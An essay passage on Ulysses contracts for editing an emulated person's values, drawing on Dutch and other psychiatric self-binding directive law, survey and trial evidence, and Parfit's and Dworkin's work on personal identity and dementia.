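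Retrospective consent is an unreliable test. Schelling imagines surviving Ahab's ordeal and thanking his rescuers, who then tell him that the other leg needs burning too. He wonders whether he would take back his thanks for fear that they would do it again. Editing someone's values raises a further problem, because the edited Ana may thank the engineer for going ahead and the unedited Ana may thank the engineer for stopping. But Hallich's distinction between being justified and being right is still useful, because it suggests that Ana's clause might permit the engineer to ignore her on Wednesday without giving her a right to demand that the engineer do so.

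### What one self might owe another

All these answers assume that one of the two wills should prevail. In *The Just Soul*, Sebo argues that a person's selves can owe each other a compromise. He imagines a poet who likes early mornings and a punk musician, Doug, who likes to drink until dawn. A scientist destroys their bodies and puts both personalities into one new body, which the poet controls by day and Doug by night. Neither remembers the other's hours. It would clearly be wrong for Doug to ruin the poet's mornings and threaten to do worse if the poet resisted. The scientist then gives them shared memories, then many shared desires, and finally a shared habit of calling the whole human being "me". Sebo finds no step at which the threats become acceptable, although by the end the two are as closely connected as an ordinary person's day self and night self.

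On Sebo's account, the duties still hold because the two remain in what the philosopher John Rawls called the circumstances of justice. They want different lives, have to share scarce resources, have roughly equal powers, and can hurt each other. They should agree on fair rules and bind each other only as far as the rules require. If a fair rule gives each of them four hours' sleep, the poet may in an extreme case slip Doug a sleeping pill. Sebo accepts that selves who share a body may interfere with each other far more often than friends may, because so much more of what each does affects the other.

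This rules out dismissing Ana's objection on Wednesday, but it doesn't always rule out edit A. If on Wednesday she wishes the craving would go, she and Monday's Ana don't have rival ideas of how to live and have little to compromise over. If she has come to see the craving as part of a life worth having, removing it would end the disagreement by eliminating one side. Sebo warns against resolving such conflicts by conditioning the selves always to want the same things.

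His argument is harder to extend to edit C. The poet and Doug take turns, so each can retaliate. Monday's Ana can bind the loyal Ana who comes after her, but the loyal Ana can do nothing to her in return, so they lack the rough equality that Sebo's argument uses. This would change if Monday's Ana were saved and could run again. The loyal Ana could then delete her, and Monday's Ana could arrange in advance for the loyal Ana's removal. Each would have something to fear from the other and a reason to want fair rules. Sebo's argument doesn't require him to decide whether they are also two persons.

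### Changes of mind in contract law

Contract law usually holds people to agreements they have come to regret, but Schelling points out that a person cannot make a legally binding promise to herself, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. Under American law as he described it, someone could check in to a weight-loss farm and tell the managers to hold him there, but they would have to let him out when he asked. Ana's clause has the same problem. The engineer has promised Ana that he will ignore her, and ordinarily she could release him from that promise on Wednesday.

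Some courts have gone further and refused to hold people to promises they made to others. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) discusses *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 2000. A married couple had frozen embryos during fertility treatment and signed clinic consent forms that gave the embryos to the wife if they separated. When they divorced, she wanted to use the four that remained and he objected. The court found that the forms were not a binding agreement between the spouses, and said it would not have enforced even a clear agreement that would make someone a parent against his will. A New York court had enforced a similar form in 1998.

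Matsumura calls the reasoning in such cases the "different selves rationale", because the courts protect a later self from an earlier self's choice. He argues that this rationale gives no reason to favour the later self. The husband's agreement to let his wife use the embryos and his later wish to have them destroyed were both decisions about parenthood, so the importance of parenthood cannot show which should stand. Matsumura also thinks that a person's identity over time depends partly on being able to commit to a future, and that this generally favours enforcing the earlier agreement.

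Bagchi (2018) makes the opposing case in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*. People keep thinking after they make commitments, and Bagchi regards the ability to revise a commitment in light of new values as part of moral agency. People reasonably disagree about how much to value constancy and growth. A liberal state should therefore not enforce a promise merely for the sake of keeping it, although contract law may have other reasons to do so.

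One such reason existed in *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, where the wife had gone through treatment on the understanding that the embryos would be hers. Nobody relies on edit A in that way. If Ana cancels, the engineer loses at most a fee, which Ana could pay. In edit C the firm would lose control over Ana's values, but that is a poor reason to enforce the contract against her.

Ana could also make a milder commitment by leaving a deposit on Monday that she forfeits if she cancels, much like the fine of 3 in the example. Schelling noted that people are less exposed to coercion if breaking such a contract costs them money than if others can force them to carry it out. Ana might still cancel, but the engineer would never have to edit her while she was telling him to stop.

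### Three contracts Ana might sign

Ana's clause about the craving is one of several that she could add to her file:

- Edit me even if I later refuse.
- Never edit me, even if I later ask.
- Restore me if anyone edits me without my permission.

Under the first contract, the engineer edits Ana's mind while she objects. The only permission he has is the one she gave on Monday, so that permission must authorize the edit and also override her refusal. Under the second, he leaves her mind alone, which requires nobody's permission. Her request allows him to edit her but doesn't oblige him to. The second contract therefore needs much less justification, as long as it binds only that engineer. If it also blocks Ana's own access to her mind, or forbids every other engineer to work for her, it limits her control over herself, and that limit must be justified.

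Mistakes under the two contracts also have different consequences. If the engineer wrongly withholds an edit, Ana keeps her judgement and can ask again next month. If he wrongly imposes one, she may lose the values that would have led her to complain. But waiting can also do serious damage. Standing and Lawlor argue that allowing a harm can in some cases be as wrong as doing one. If the craving leads Ana to spend the money that pays for her servers, an engineer who stands by because of an old instruction may share the blame.

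The instruction **"Edit me even if I later refuse"** is easiest to defend for edit A. Ana disowns the craving on Monday and has a record of relapsing, and there is reason to think that on Wednesday she still holds the values behind her instruction. Even then, a deposit or a few days' delay would be worth trying first. The case is much weaker for edit B. Suppose on Wednesday she says deleting the memory would betray the person who died. She already had the attachment behind that refusal on Monday, along with her wish for relief, and it's hard to see why the wish should express who she is better than the attachment does. With edit C, her refusal would express the same independence she had when she signed, so by Franklin-Hall's condition the firm should stop.

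The firm would also be a bad choice of agent for edit C, since it profits from ignoring her. Schelling's greatest worry about enforceable vows was that people would be pressured to make them. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in custody if she agreed to be sterilized. If Ulysses clauses became legal, a firm could make one a condition of running time, and Ana would lose her chance to change her mind before she had begun to reconsider.

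**Never edit me, even if I later ask.** Ana might sign this because she expects the firm to keep pressing her until she agrees. Schelling notes that people can gain bargaining power by restricting their own options. If everyone knows that Ana cannot accept edit C, the firm gains nothing by pressing her, though it may replace her with someone who can accept it. The contract would also help if an operator had tampered with her mood to make her ask for an edit.

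The difficulty is the word "never". Schelling describes someone who renounces smoking under penalty and then learns that he is terminally ill or isn't susceptible to the harm. Ana's values could change through ordinary reflection, or the craving could become unbearable, and after ten years her request might represent her far better than the contract does. Standing and Lawlor want patients to be free to change or cancel their contracts later. Ana could require three requests a month apart, all made while she has secure running time and access to an independent adviser. That would screen out most requests made under pressure or during a bad week, while still letting her act on a settled change of mind.

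**Restore me if anyone edits me without my permission.** Under this contract too, the engineer may have to change a mind over its owner's protest. Suppose an intruder makes Ana loyal to the firm, and the loyal Ana begs to stay as she is. The case for restoring her is that the intruder wronged her by taking values she was entitled to keep, and that she asked beforehand to have them back. Restoring her wouldn't correct a mistake of her own, and she may have no surviving values that the contract expresses better than her plea does. The trigger is also easier to check than anyone's deepest concerns, since an independent record of changes to her file could show whether she had agreed.

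But the loyal Ana did not commit the wrong, and her protest is sincere. An hour after the intrusion, almost everything that distinguishes her from the earlier Ana is the intruder's work. After ten years she will have friendships and convictions of her own, and restoring the old Ana may destroy them. The original wrong is just as serious, but undoing it now takes much more from her. Ana should therefore set a time limit on restoration when she signs, and say what she wants done with memories formed after the intrusion. A further problem is how anyone could carry out a restoration against her protest.

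The fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* shows how easily a contract can leave open whether the self before or after an edit has authority. LoadBear, the emulation of a man who died in 2028, lets strangers run copies of him if they accept his terms. They may edit a copy only with his prior permission, or if a recognized third party verifies that editing him without consent is the least bad option under the law. Consent requires a competent mind, so agreements made while he is drunk don't count. The terms treat returning a copy to an earlier state as much the same as deleting him, and require that copy's prior consent. If someone secretly edits a copy who then likes the result, the terms don't settle whether he can veto his own restoration, or whether a request he made before the edit already counts as his consent.

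## What psychiatric advance directives show

Some psychiatric patients have signed real contracts of this kind. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that when she becomes manic she spends her savings, insults her friends and refuses to see a doctor. When she recovers a few weeks later, she has to repair the damage. While she is well, she can write down what she wants other people to do next time.

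Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, distinguish three documents a patient could use. She can write and sign an ordinary psychiatric advance directive on her own. She writes a joint crisis plan with her treatment team, and a team member also signs it. A self-binding directive is also a joint document, but in it she consents to compulsory admission or treatment, and she cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Only the self-binding directive is a Ulysses contract. Few patients have one, so much of the evidence about directives comes from documents that do not bind patients in this way.

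### How the Dutch directive works

The Netherlands has had rules for self-binding since 2008. In January 2020 it replaced them with chapter 4 of the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), its law on compulsory mental health care. Suppose that a patient called Els wants to make a directive. She must be at least 16 and able to weigh her own interests in matters of psychiatric care. She and the clinician in charge of her care write the document together, and it has to state:

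- the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm
- the care that clinicians may then give, and the longest time for which they may give it
- the circumstances in which that care ends
- the period for which the directive is valid
- the relatives or friends whom clinicians should contact.

An independent doctor, or another type of expert designated by the health minister, states in writing whether Els has capacity. Els, her clinician and the institution's medical director then sign and date the directive. The medical director sends certified copies to several people, including the public prosecutor.

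Els chooses what triggers her directive. She might write that clinicians should act if she stops her medication and goes three nights without sleep. The law's definition of serious harm includes danger to life, serious financial damage and social ruin, so she can name the losses she fears most.

Els's signature does not by itself allow anyone to treat her by force. If the signs appear and she refuses help, the public prosecutor prepares a petition to the court. A psychiatrist who is independent of the care provider and has not treated Els for at least a year assesses her and receives a copy of the directive. Els has a right to a lawyer, and a civil judge decides the case. In ordinary cases, according to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025), the judge asks whether a mental disorder is creating a risk of harm, and whether the proposed care is proportionate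 and a last resort. Ana's contract for edit A is much cruder, because the same engineer checks the condition and makes the edit.

Els can change or withdraw her directive before it expires, but the rules for making one also apply to withdrawing it. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) read the law the same way in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. Els therefore cannot cancel the directive by tearing it up while manic. But even when she is well, she needs a capacity statement and, apparently, the signatures of her clinician and the director to withdraw it. It is hard to see why she should need their agreement to stop consenting.

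The law does not fully settle what should happen if Els meets her own trigger while she can still weigh her interests. This might happen because the law does not list loss of capacity among the circumstances that the directive must describe. Yet under the law's general principles, carers should honour the wishes of a patient who can weigh her interests, unless her life is in acute danger or she poses a serious risk to others. If Els is overspending but competent, the law gives some support to both her directive and her present refusal. Davis's argument about patients who are still competent to refuse concerns the same conflict.

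### The cost of checking

All these checks take time. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that authorization can take more than four weeks, while mania can become severe within days. In a Dutch interview study with the same main title, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) spoke to a nurse practitioner who had applied to activate a patient's directive. Everyone, including the court, agreed that the case was urgent and that three days should be enough, but the authorization still came late. Van Melle and colleagues add that very few Dutch patients have completed a directive, and that clinicians rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one.

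*Choosing to limit choice* (2012), which examined the 2008 rules, had already argued that too much detailed regulation threatens the empowerment that directives are supposed to bring. Van Melle and colleagues favour a faster route, in which the patient's psychiatrist and a person she trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. The government has also drafted a bill with a shorter court procedure. The bill's explanatory notes, the *Memorie van toelichting*, propose that clinicians could sometimes begin temporary compulsory care under a directive before the judge has ruled.

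The delay that makes the Dutch directive nearly useless in a fast-moving crisis would usually be acceptable for edits, because most are less urgent. If a court takes a month to consider whether Ana really wants edit B, she grieves for another month but can still choose either way. A craving that is emptying her bank account might need a quicker decision, but the firm could protect her money in the meantime without editing her mind.

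### Binding requests and binding refusals

German law gives more weight to refusals than to requests in advance directives. Gloeckler and colleagues explain that doctors there must respect a patient's advance refusal of psychiatric treatment even after a court has committed her to hospital. They may detain her to protect other people, but they may not give her the treatment she refused. She cannot, however, require them to treat her by force at a threshold she sets herself, because the statutory criteria for involuntary treatment still apply.

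A German patient can revoke her directive without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, since a patient who drops an earlier refusal is only accepting care, which carries little risk. This reasoning does not apply well to Ana's "Never edit me" contract, because accepting an edit can be much riskier than accepting care.

Switzerland and the Netherlands let clinicians override a refusal of psychiatric treatment in some cases where they would have to respect a refusal of other medical treatment. A US federal appeals court rejected a similar rule in *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003). Nancy Hargrave, who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, had signed a directive refusing all psychiatric medication. A Vermont statute allowed the state to ask a court to override such a refusal if the patient was committed and had not improved significantly after clinicians had followed the directive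 for 45 days. The appeals court held that the statute discriminated against people with mental illness by exposing their directives to a challenge that other patients' directives did not face.

Washington State allows something closer to the Dutch directive. Under its statute on mental health advance directives, a person can choose, while competent, to make her directive irrevocable during any period of incapacity. She can also consent in it to up to 14 days of inpatient treatment. If she later refuses admission, the hospital may still admit her, provided its clinicians find that she lacks capacity and needs inpatient care.

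England and Wales have no self-binding directive. Scholten and colleagues describe how a patient can approximate one by asking in advance to be assessed and admitted when particular symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary. The Mental Health Act 2025 introduced advance choice documents, in which people record while they have capacity how they would want to be treated in a future crisis. Health bodies will have to tell people about these documents and help them write one, and clinicians will have to consider what they contain. The government plans to bring the Act into force in stages over several years. An advance choice document can influence a decision to detain or treat someone, but it does not bind that person to the treatment.

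### Who wants to be bound

The largest survey on self-binding comes from the United Kingdom. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a questionnaire that the charity Bipolar UK emailed for the researchers to 20,134 people in October 2017. About 5.6% completed it, counting both patients and carers. Of the 932 respondents who reported a clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was probably or definitely a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 were against it.

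Gergel and colleagues also asked respondents for their reasons and received 621 written answers. They set aside 56 because they could not tell whether the writer had understood the idea. Of the remaining 565 respondents, 463 endorsed self-binding, and 411 of those said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Many described a definite shift, and some said they became a different person. Only 58 supporters mentioned practical benefits such as reducing risk or ensuring treatment, even though mental health law in their countries relies largely on risk.

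Among the 65 respondents who rejected self-binding and gave usable reasons, 33 raised practical problems, often that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Twenty-six thought that what they want when unwell can be valid, and 26 objected that the directive would harm their autonomy or rights. Some gave more than one reason. One respondent, who claimed the right to make bad decisions, wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done while manic, and did far more damage when depressed. This person expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both the mania and the depression.

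The figures do not show that three quarters of people with bipolar disorder want a Ulysses contract. Most of the people the charity contacted did not reply, and the respondents who gave reasons were mainly white, female and well educated. The question also began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. It asked whether a care plan should be respected when the person no longer agrees with it, but did not mention detention or force, so respondents may have agreed to something milder than Els's directive. Many respondents did, however, know the subject from experience. About a third had been formally detained, including 36% of the supporters and 25% of the opponents.

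Gergel and colleagues think the answers count against proposals to enforce a directive while the patient still has capacity. Most respondents seemed to assume that clinicians would overrule them only after they had lost the ability to decide. If so, their support does not extend to a firm that edits Ana while she is lucid.

### Pressure and wrong timing

People who have lived with these directives worry most about whether anyone will use them properly. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients who had a self-binding directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", but she found it hard to tell ordinary excitement from hypomania, a milder form of mania. Another patient's sister called the clinic to say that things were going badly. Staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within a few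 weeks it was clear that the sister was right. A third patient had asked in her directive for medication immediately on admission, but she went without it for a week because the ward did not know about the directive.

Waiting too long defeats the purpose of the directive, and acting too early means forcing treatment on someone who may just be in a good mood. Potthoff and colleagues heard similar concerns in Germany when they consulted six patients, six relatives, five professionals and five researchers. Participants feared that a doctor could wrongly decide that a patient lacked capacity when applying the directive, or that she had regained it when she asked to revoke it. They suggested that two psychiatrists, one of them independent, should assess capacity. German law does not provide for self-binding directives, so the participants were imagining how one would work.

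A German professional also described families in which ordinary quarrels about how to live get mixed up with the illness. During one, a relative might produce the directive and say that it now applies. The danger for Ana is greater, because the firm controls the records that would show whether the trigger has occurred. Dutch law at least keeps the care provider from deciding alone.

Some of the benefits participants described involved no force. A directive can remind a patient who is becoming ill of what she wanted and persuade her to accept help voluntarily. Staff can also offer extra support at home when early signs appear. The engineer could similarly show Ana on Wednesday what she wrote on Monday and ask whether she still agrees. If she does, he does not need to override her.

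Scholten and colleagues compared studies from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom and found that undue influence was an important worry in all of them. Relatives and clinicians who help to write a directive may have interests of their own. Scholten and colleagues suggest that a trusted relative or a neutral helper should take part. Participants rarely mentioned two problems that philosophers discuss at length, namely whether the patient who signed is the same person as the one clinicians treat, and whether her consent has expired.

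van Melle and colleagues suggest that such objections do not apply in practice, but this goes further than the interviews allow. They found their seven patients through clinicians who worked with directives, and three of the seven were employed in mental health services. As they acknowledge, people who had decided against a directive might well have been more critical. Bipolar patients also have less reason to worry about identity, because they usually recover and can speak again for the person who signed. Someone whose values had changed for good would not have that reassurance.

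### What the trials tested

Several randomized trials have examined whether planning ahead reduces compulsory treatment. Henderson and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, assigned 160 patients in southern England to make a joint crisis plan or receive usual care. Over 15 months, 13% of the planning group had a compulsory admission, compared with 27% of the usual-care group.

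The larger CRIMSON trial did not confirm this result. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment for people with psychosis*, followed 569 patients in England for 18 months. In the planning group, 18% were admitted compulsorily, compared with 20% in the control group. The odds of admission were 10% lower with planning, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 42% lower to 39% higher, so the trial could not rule out moderate benefit or harm. Many clinicians did not fully engage in the planning, which may have weakened its effect.

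*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission Among People With Mental Illness* (Tinland and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial of 394 people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder who had had a compulsory admission in the previous year. Half were offered a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness, to help them write a directive. Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, against 39.9% of the group receiving usual care, a difference of about 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 22).

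Before the French results appeared, *Crisis-planning interventions for people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder* (Molyneaux and colleagues, 2019) pooled five trials with 1,102 participants and found that planning lowered the risk of compulsory admission by about a quarter. Together with the French trial, this suggests that helping people to plan can work, though CRIMSON shows that giving clinicians a new form to complete may achieve little.

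These trials did not test self-binding clauses. They let patients state their wishes, and the researchers counted it as success when fewer patients were admitted against their will. But a self-binding directive could work as its owner intended and still increase compulsory admissions. Gergel and colleagues similarly argue that avoiding involuntary treatment cannot be the only measure of success. To test the clause, researchers would have to compare patients who had it with similar patients whose plans left it out, and check whether early compulsion prevented the harms each patient had named. Without such a trial, the fall in compulsory admissions supports planning but is little evidence either way about overriding a refusal.

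### The right to refuse now

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention of the same name, objects to ever overriding a person's refusal of treatment. Its General Comment No. 1 (2014) argued that tests of mental capacity are a flawed basis for taking away a person's power to decide, and called for an end to involuntary treatment. In the Committee's view, people with a diagnosis should be able to refuse treatment on the same terms as anyone else, with support in deciding if they want it. On this view, Els's refusal during mania is still her decision, and her earlier signature does not allow clinicians to force treatment on her.

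The committee also wants people with disabilities to be able to make advance directives and choose when they take effect, without a finding that they lack capacity. But if Els uses that freedom to ask clinicians to ignore her next refusal, the committee cannot respect both her plan and her right to refuse at the time.

Gergel and colleagues reply that many patients want this option and see it as a gain in autonomy. One respondent who already gave staff permission to detain her if necessary said doing so "gives back the power to me". A rule meant to protect such people would prevent them from managing their illness as they have chosen. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that involuntary treatment always violates the patient's rights, at least where she understood the treatment and asked for it.

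The survey does much less to defend involuntary treatment in general. Els's request doesn't authorize anyone to treat a neighbour who never signed anything, and the 65 respondents who rejected self-binding are entitled to refuse it, however large the majority against them. The survey shows that people in Els's position can want the arrangement for understandable reasons, but it doesn't settle whether her request should still count when she is shouting at the staff to let her go. Settling that still requires arguments like Franklin-Hall's, about which decision better expresses the values she holds now.

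### Illness and edit compared

Even someone who accepts Els's directive could reject a similar contract for an edit. The directive has several features that make it easier to defend:

| | Els's directive | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience beforehand | Earlier episodes of illness | Many cravings, but not the edit | None | None |
| Return to the earlier state | Usual after an episode | None | None | None |
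| Outside test of capacity | Can detect severe illness | May detect a strong craving | Ana would probably pass | Ana would probably pass |
| Time limit | Written into the directive | None | None | None |
| Revision afterwards | By Els when she is well | By Ana with most of her old values | By Ana without the memory | By Ana with a new loyalty |

These differences arise because the two contracts authorize different things. Illness has changed Els, and the treatment is supposed to change her back. Under the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, one permitted aim of compulsory care is to restore a person's mental health so that she regains as much of her autonomy as possible. Edit C would change someone who is well, and in that respect it resembles the onset of the mania more than the medication. Els's directive is closest to Ana's contract to be restored if an intruder edits her, because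 in both, the signatory asks others to undo a change she did not choose.

Experience matters because Els knows both states she is choosing between. She has been manic, has seen the bills afterwards, and can describe the early signs in detail. One Dutch patient told van Melle and colleagues that each time she fell ill she learned more, such as which drugs she could tolerate, and added it to her directive. Ana has comparable knowledge of her craving, so her prediction about Wednesday's refusal deserves some trust. She has no such knowledge of herself after edit C, and she will be able to write only one contract before she finds out what she is like then.

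Capacity assessments are unreliable in borderline cases, as the interviews show, but they at least give people other than the patient signs to look for. Severe mania affects sleep, speech and reasoning, and a sister or an independent psychiatrist may recognize it. Ana would show no such signs when she refused edit B on Wednesday, or when she praised the firm a week after edit C. A rule that let the firm act only when Ana lacked capacity would therefore protect her refusal, but it would not help anyone who wanted to rescue her after edit C.

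The time limit reduces the harm a mistake can do. A mistake is still serious, because if clinicians activate Els's directive too early, she may lose weeks of her freedom and have a frightening experience. Medication can also do lasting harm, and under Dutch law, those involved must consider the long-term effects of compulsory care. But once the episode is over, Els can complain, narrow the trigger or withdraw her consent. If she keeps the directive, that counts as a new endorsement from someone who has lived under it. By contrast, if edit C were permanent, it would turn the person reviewing the contract into a loyal employee of the firm that benefits from it.

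Edit A does better than it appears to in the table, because it is meant to keep the earlier state from returning. But Ana has no second chance if the engineers also remove something she would have wanted to keep.

A temporary edit, like the loyalty that fades after a year, would be more like the directive. Suppose engineers could suppress Ana's craving for a month and then let it come back. After a few rounds, she would know her alternatives about as well as Els knows hers. The same schedule would be harder to keep for edit C, because the loyal Ana might ask the firm in the last week to make her loyalty permanent. The self-binding clause would then have to guarantee that the edit ended on time, whatever she said.

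## Whether the edited person is still the one who agreed

Unlike Els after an episode of mania, an edited Ana may not return on her own to the values she held when she signed. Suppose she accepts edit C for one year, and on Monday tells the engineer to remove the loyalty on the anniversary, whatever she says by then. A year later she is lucid, well informed and devoted to the firm, and she asks him to leave the loyalty in place.

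Monday's instruction appears to fail whether or not the loyal Ana is the person who signed it. If she is, she is a competent adult who has changed her mind, and her refusal seems to count for at least as much as her old instruction. If she is someone else, Monday's Ana had no more right to consent for her than for a neighbour.

The original edit raises a slightly different problem, because the engineer is editing Monday's Ana, who can consent for herself. If a new person results, Ana has agreed to something like her own death, which may have been hers to choose. She has also agreed to the creation of a person with a built-in loyalty, who had no say in it.

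### How much has to carry over

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the question of whether someone is still the same person often has no deep answer. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he compared persons with nations. Some of England's people and institutions carried on after the Norman Conquest and others did not. Once a historian has described what carried on, there is nothing left to discover about whether the nation survived.

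On this view, a person continues over time through a set of psychological links. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having an old desire, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may remember nothing of a particular day when she was twenty, yet she is continuous with who she was then if strong connections link each day to the next. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) suggested a rough threshold: connectedness is strong if the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

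Suppose ordinary people keep 1,000 such links overnight, so Ana needs 500 to count as the same person. If edit A broke ten, edit B thirty and edit C a hundred, she would still have 860, well above the threshold. But this count gives her memory of breakfast the same weight as her love of independence. Parfit wrote that he would prefer amnesia to surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character", so he evidently cared more about some links than others. He gave no scale for weighing them, and without one we cannot tell from the threshold whether edit C would leave enough of Ana.

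The cause of a change might matter as well as its size. On the narrowest version of the psychological view, continuity must have its normal cause, so tampering with the brain would break it by producing radical, unwanted changes of character. Changes that people deliberately make in themselves can be normal. Ana asked for her edit, so it fits neither case neatly. If wanting the change is part of what keeps her the same person, we can't test her consent by first finding out whether she is the same person.

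On the narrow version of the psychological criterion of identity, even a perfect replica made by a machine would be someone else. Parfit preferred wider versions, which accept unusual causes. Anyone who believes she survived a destructive scan into a computer must also accept a wider version, so she can't say that an edit ends her merely because engineers made it.

In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) discuss technologies that could link two people's brains until their minds merge. They suggest that a rapid, radical merger could break connectedness and amount to a kind of death, while a gradual one might let both identities persist. Speed also matters under Parfit's threshold. Engineers would break the chain if they changed 600 of Ana's 1,000 links overnight, but not if they changed 20 a night for 30 nights. Since the firm sets the pace, it could keep her "the same person"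 by working slowly, and she would end up with the same values as after the overnight change.

### The Russian and his wife

Parfit's best-known example of a promise between selves is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his later self. In middle age, cynical and clear-headed, he asks her to revoke the document.

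Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can keep refusing without relying on any theory of successive selves, because addiction impairs the smoker's judgment, while the Russian is of sound mind. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. If the Russian's wife believes this too, she is still bound by her promise only if, in some sense, the man she made it to no longer exists.

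Edit A resembles the smoker's case, since the craving distorts Ana's judgment when she asks to cancel. The anniversary clause resembles the Russian's case. To keep his promise, the engineer would have to think that the woman he made it to no longer exists. But then the woman whose mind he is about to edit never agreed to anything.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, makes the same objection to the original example. If only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it, then by the same reasoning one self cannot bind another by promising. Yet the young Russian signs away land that his later self would inherit. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed in twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by her promise. If her husband's change counts as a death, she is his widow, and a document that requires his wife's consent gives her no power. The husband has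 lost his ideals but not all his memories and traits, so he may keep some right to release her.

A defender could reply that the wife is keeping her own promise, and that the Russian's decision covered only property. This helps with the land, which can go to the peasants without anyone altering the later self, but it doesn't help the engineer, because Ana's clause covers the later self's own mind.

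If the loyal Ana is a new person, she would not owe the debts of Monday's Ana, and she would have no obvious claim to the running time that Monday's Ana had paid for. The firm could not fairly collect its fee from her as the same customer and then refuse her the service on the grounds that she is a new person.

### A low threshold for identity

Buchanan argues in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* that a person can lose a good deal of psychological continuity and still be the one who signed the directive. Most patients' directives therefore remain their own. In permanent unconsciousness and severe dementia, he argues, the damage destroys some of the preconditions for being a person. On his view, no new person then exists whose life doctors must weigh against the former person's wishes.

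By the low threshold, Ana is still the same person after any of the three edits, because she keeps most of her memories, skills and friendships. This answers the objection that a stranger signed her contract, but it also means that the loyal Ana's refusal is her own. The rest of Buchanan's answer does not apply to her, since she is plainly a person. The conflict is then between two competent statements by the same woman, and medicine ordinarily follows the later one.

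### Margo and the values people lose

Dementia is the closest precedent for a lasting change of values. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted much the same picture over and over, read mysteries without following them, and seemed remarkably happy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once demented. He asked whether doctors should obey it.

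Dworkin distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests concern what makes a life genuinely better, such as achievement or close relationships, and people think they would be mistaken not to care about them. Margo's experiential interests favour treatment. But she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin relied on the view she used to hold and concluded that doctors should follow the document.

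In earlier work on self-binding, Franklin-Hall asked which values survive in the later self. He reviews this debate in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024) and finds it implausible that critical interests always come first, because a tiny gain in them would then outweigh intense and prolonged pain.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues against looking back to a patient's earlier self at all, because a patient's interests depend on the physical and mental capacities she has now. In her view, a patient who can no longer grasp privacy or dignity is not worse off for lacking them. People may also expect living with dementia to be worse than it is. On this view, the document should not deprive Margo of a life she enjoys.

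The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that former values can matter, but only much later in Alzheimer's disease than Dworkin thought. On her account, someone who values a thing can say something about why it is good and can recognize that she might be wrong about it. Many patients in the middle stages still do this without any view of their lives as a whole, and Jaworska treats their changed values like anyone else's. She later required only the capacity to care about something in a sustained way.

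Franklin-Hall argues that, on Jaworska's view, whether an old value still matters depends on unrelated facts. He imagines a Ms. Bell, who once wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family and now happily gives them to neighbours. Suppose that at 85 she no longer cares about keeping the heirlooms in the family but still cares about other things, and at 88 she no longer cares about anything. On Jaworska's view, her old wish would stop mattering at 85 and start mattering again at 88, although she has lost that concern at both ages.

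He proposes considering each value separately. A person is answerable for dropping a value if she can still understand and appreciate why she held it, because it then makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. If illness has taken that ability away, she has not revised the value. He quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind." Her earlier value still bears on what is good for her, alongside whatever she cares about now.

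### When the changed person can argue back

Unlike Margo, the loyal Ana can defend her new life against her old document, which weakens the case for deferring to her earlier view. She has a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin's reason for consulting the earlier one does not apply. When he wrote that value "cannot be poured into a life from the outside", he was arguing that people benefit only from goods they endorse. The loyal Ana endorses hers, so the remark does not count against edit C, though it sounds like an objection to it. If the earlier themes of her life had authority over her competent judgment, ordinary people would also be held to the lives they had already been leading.

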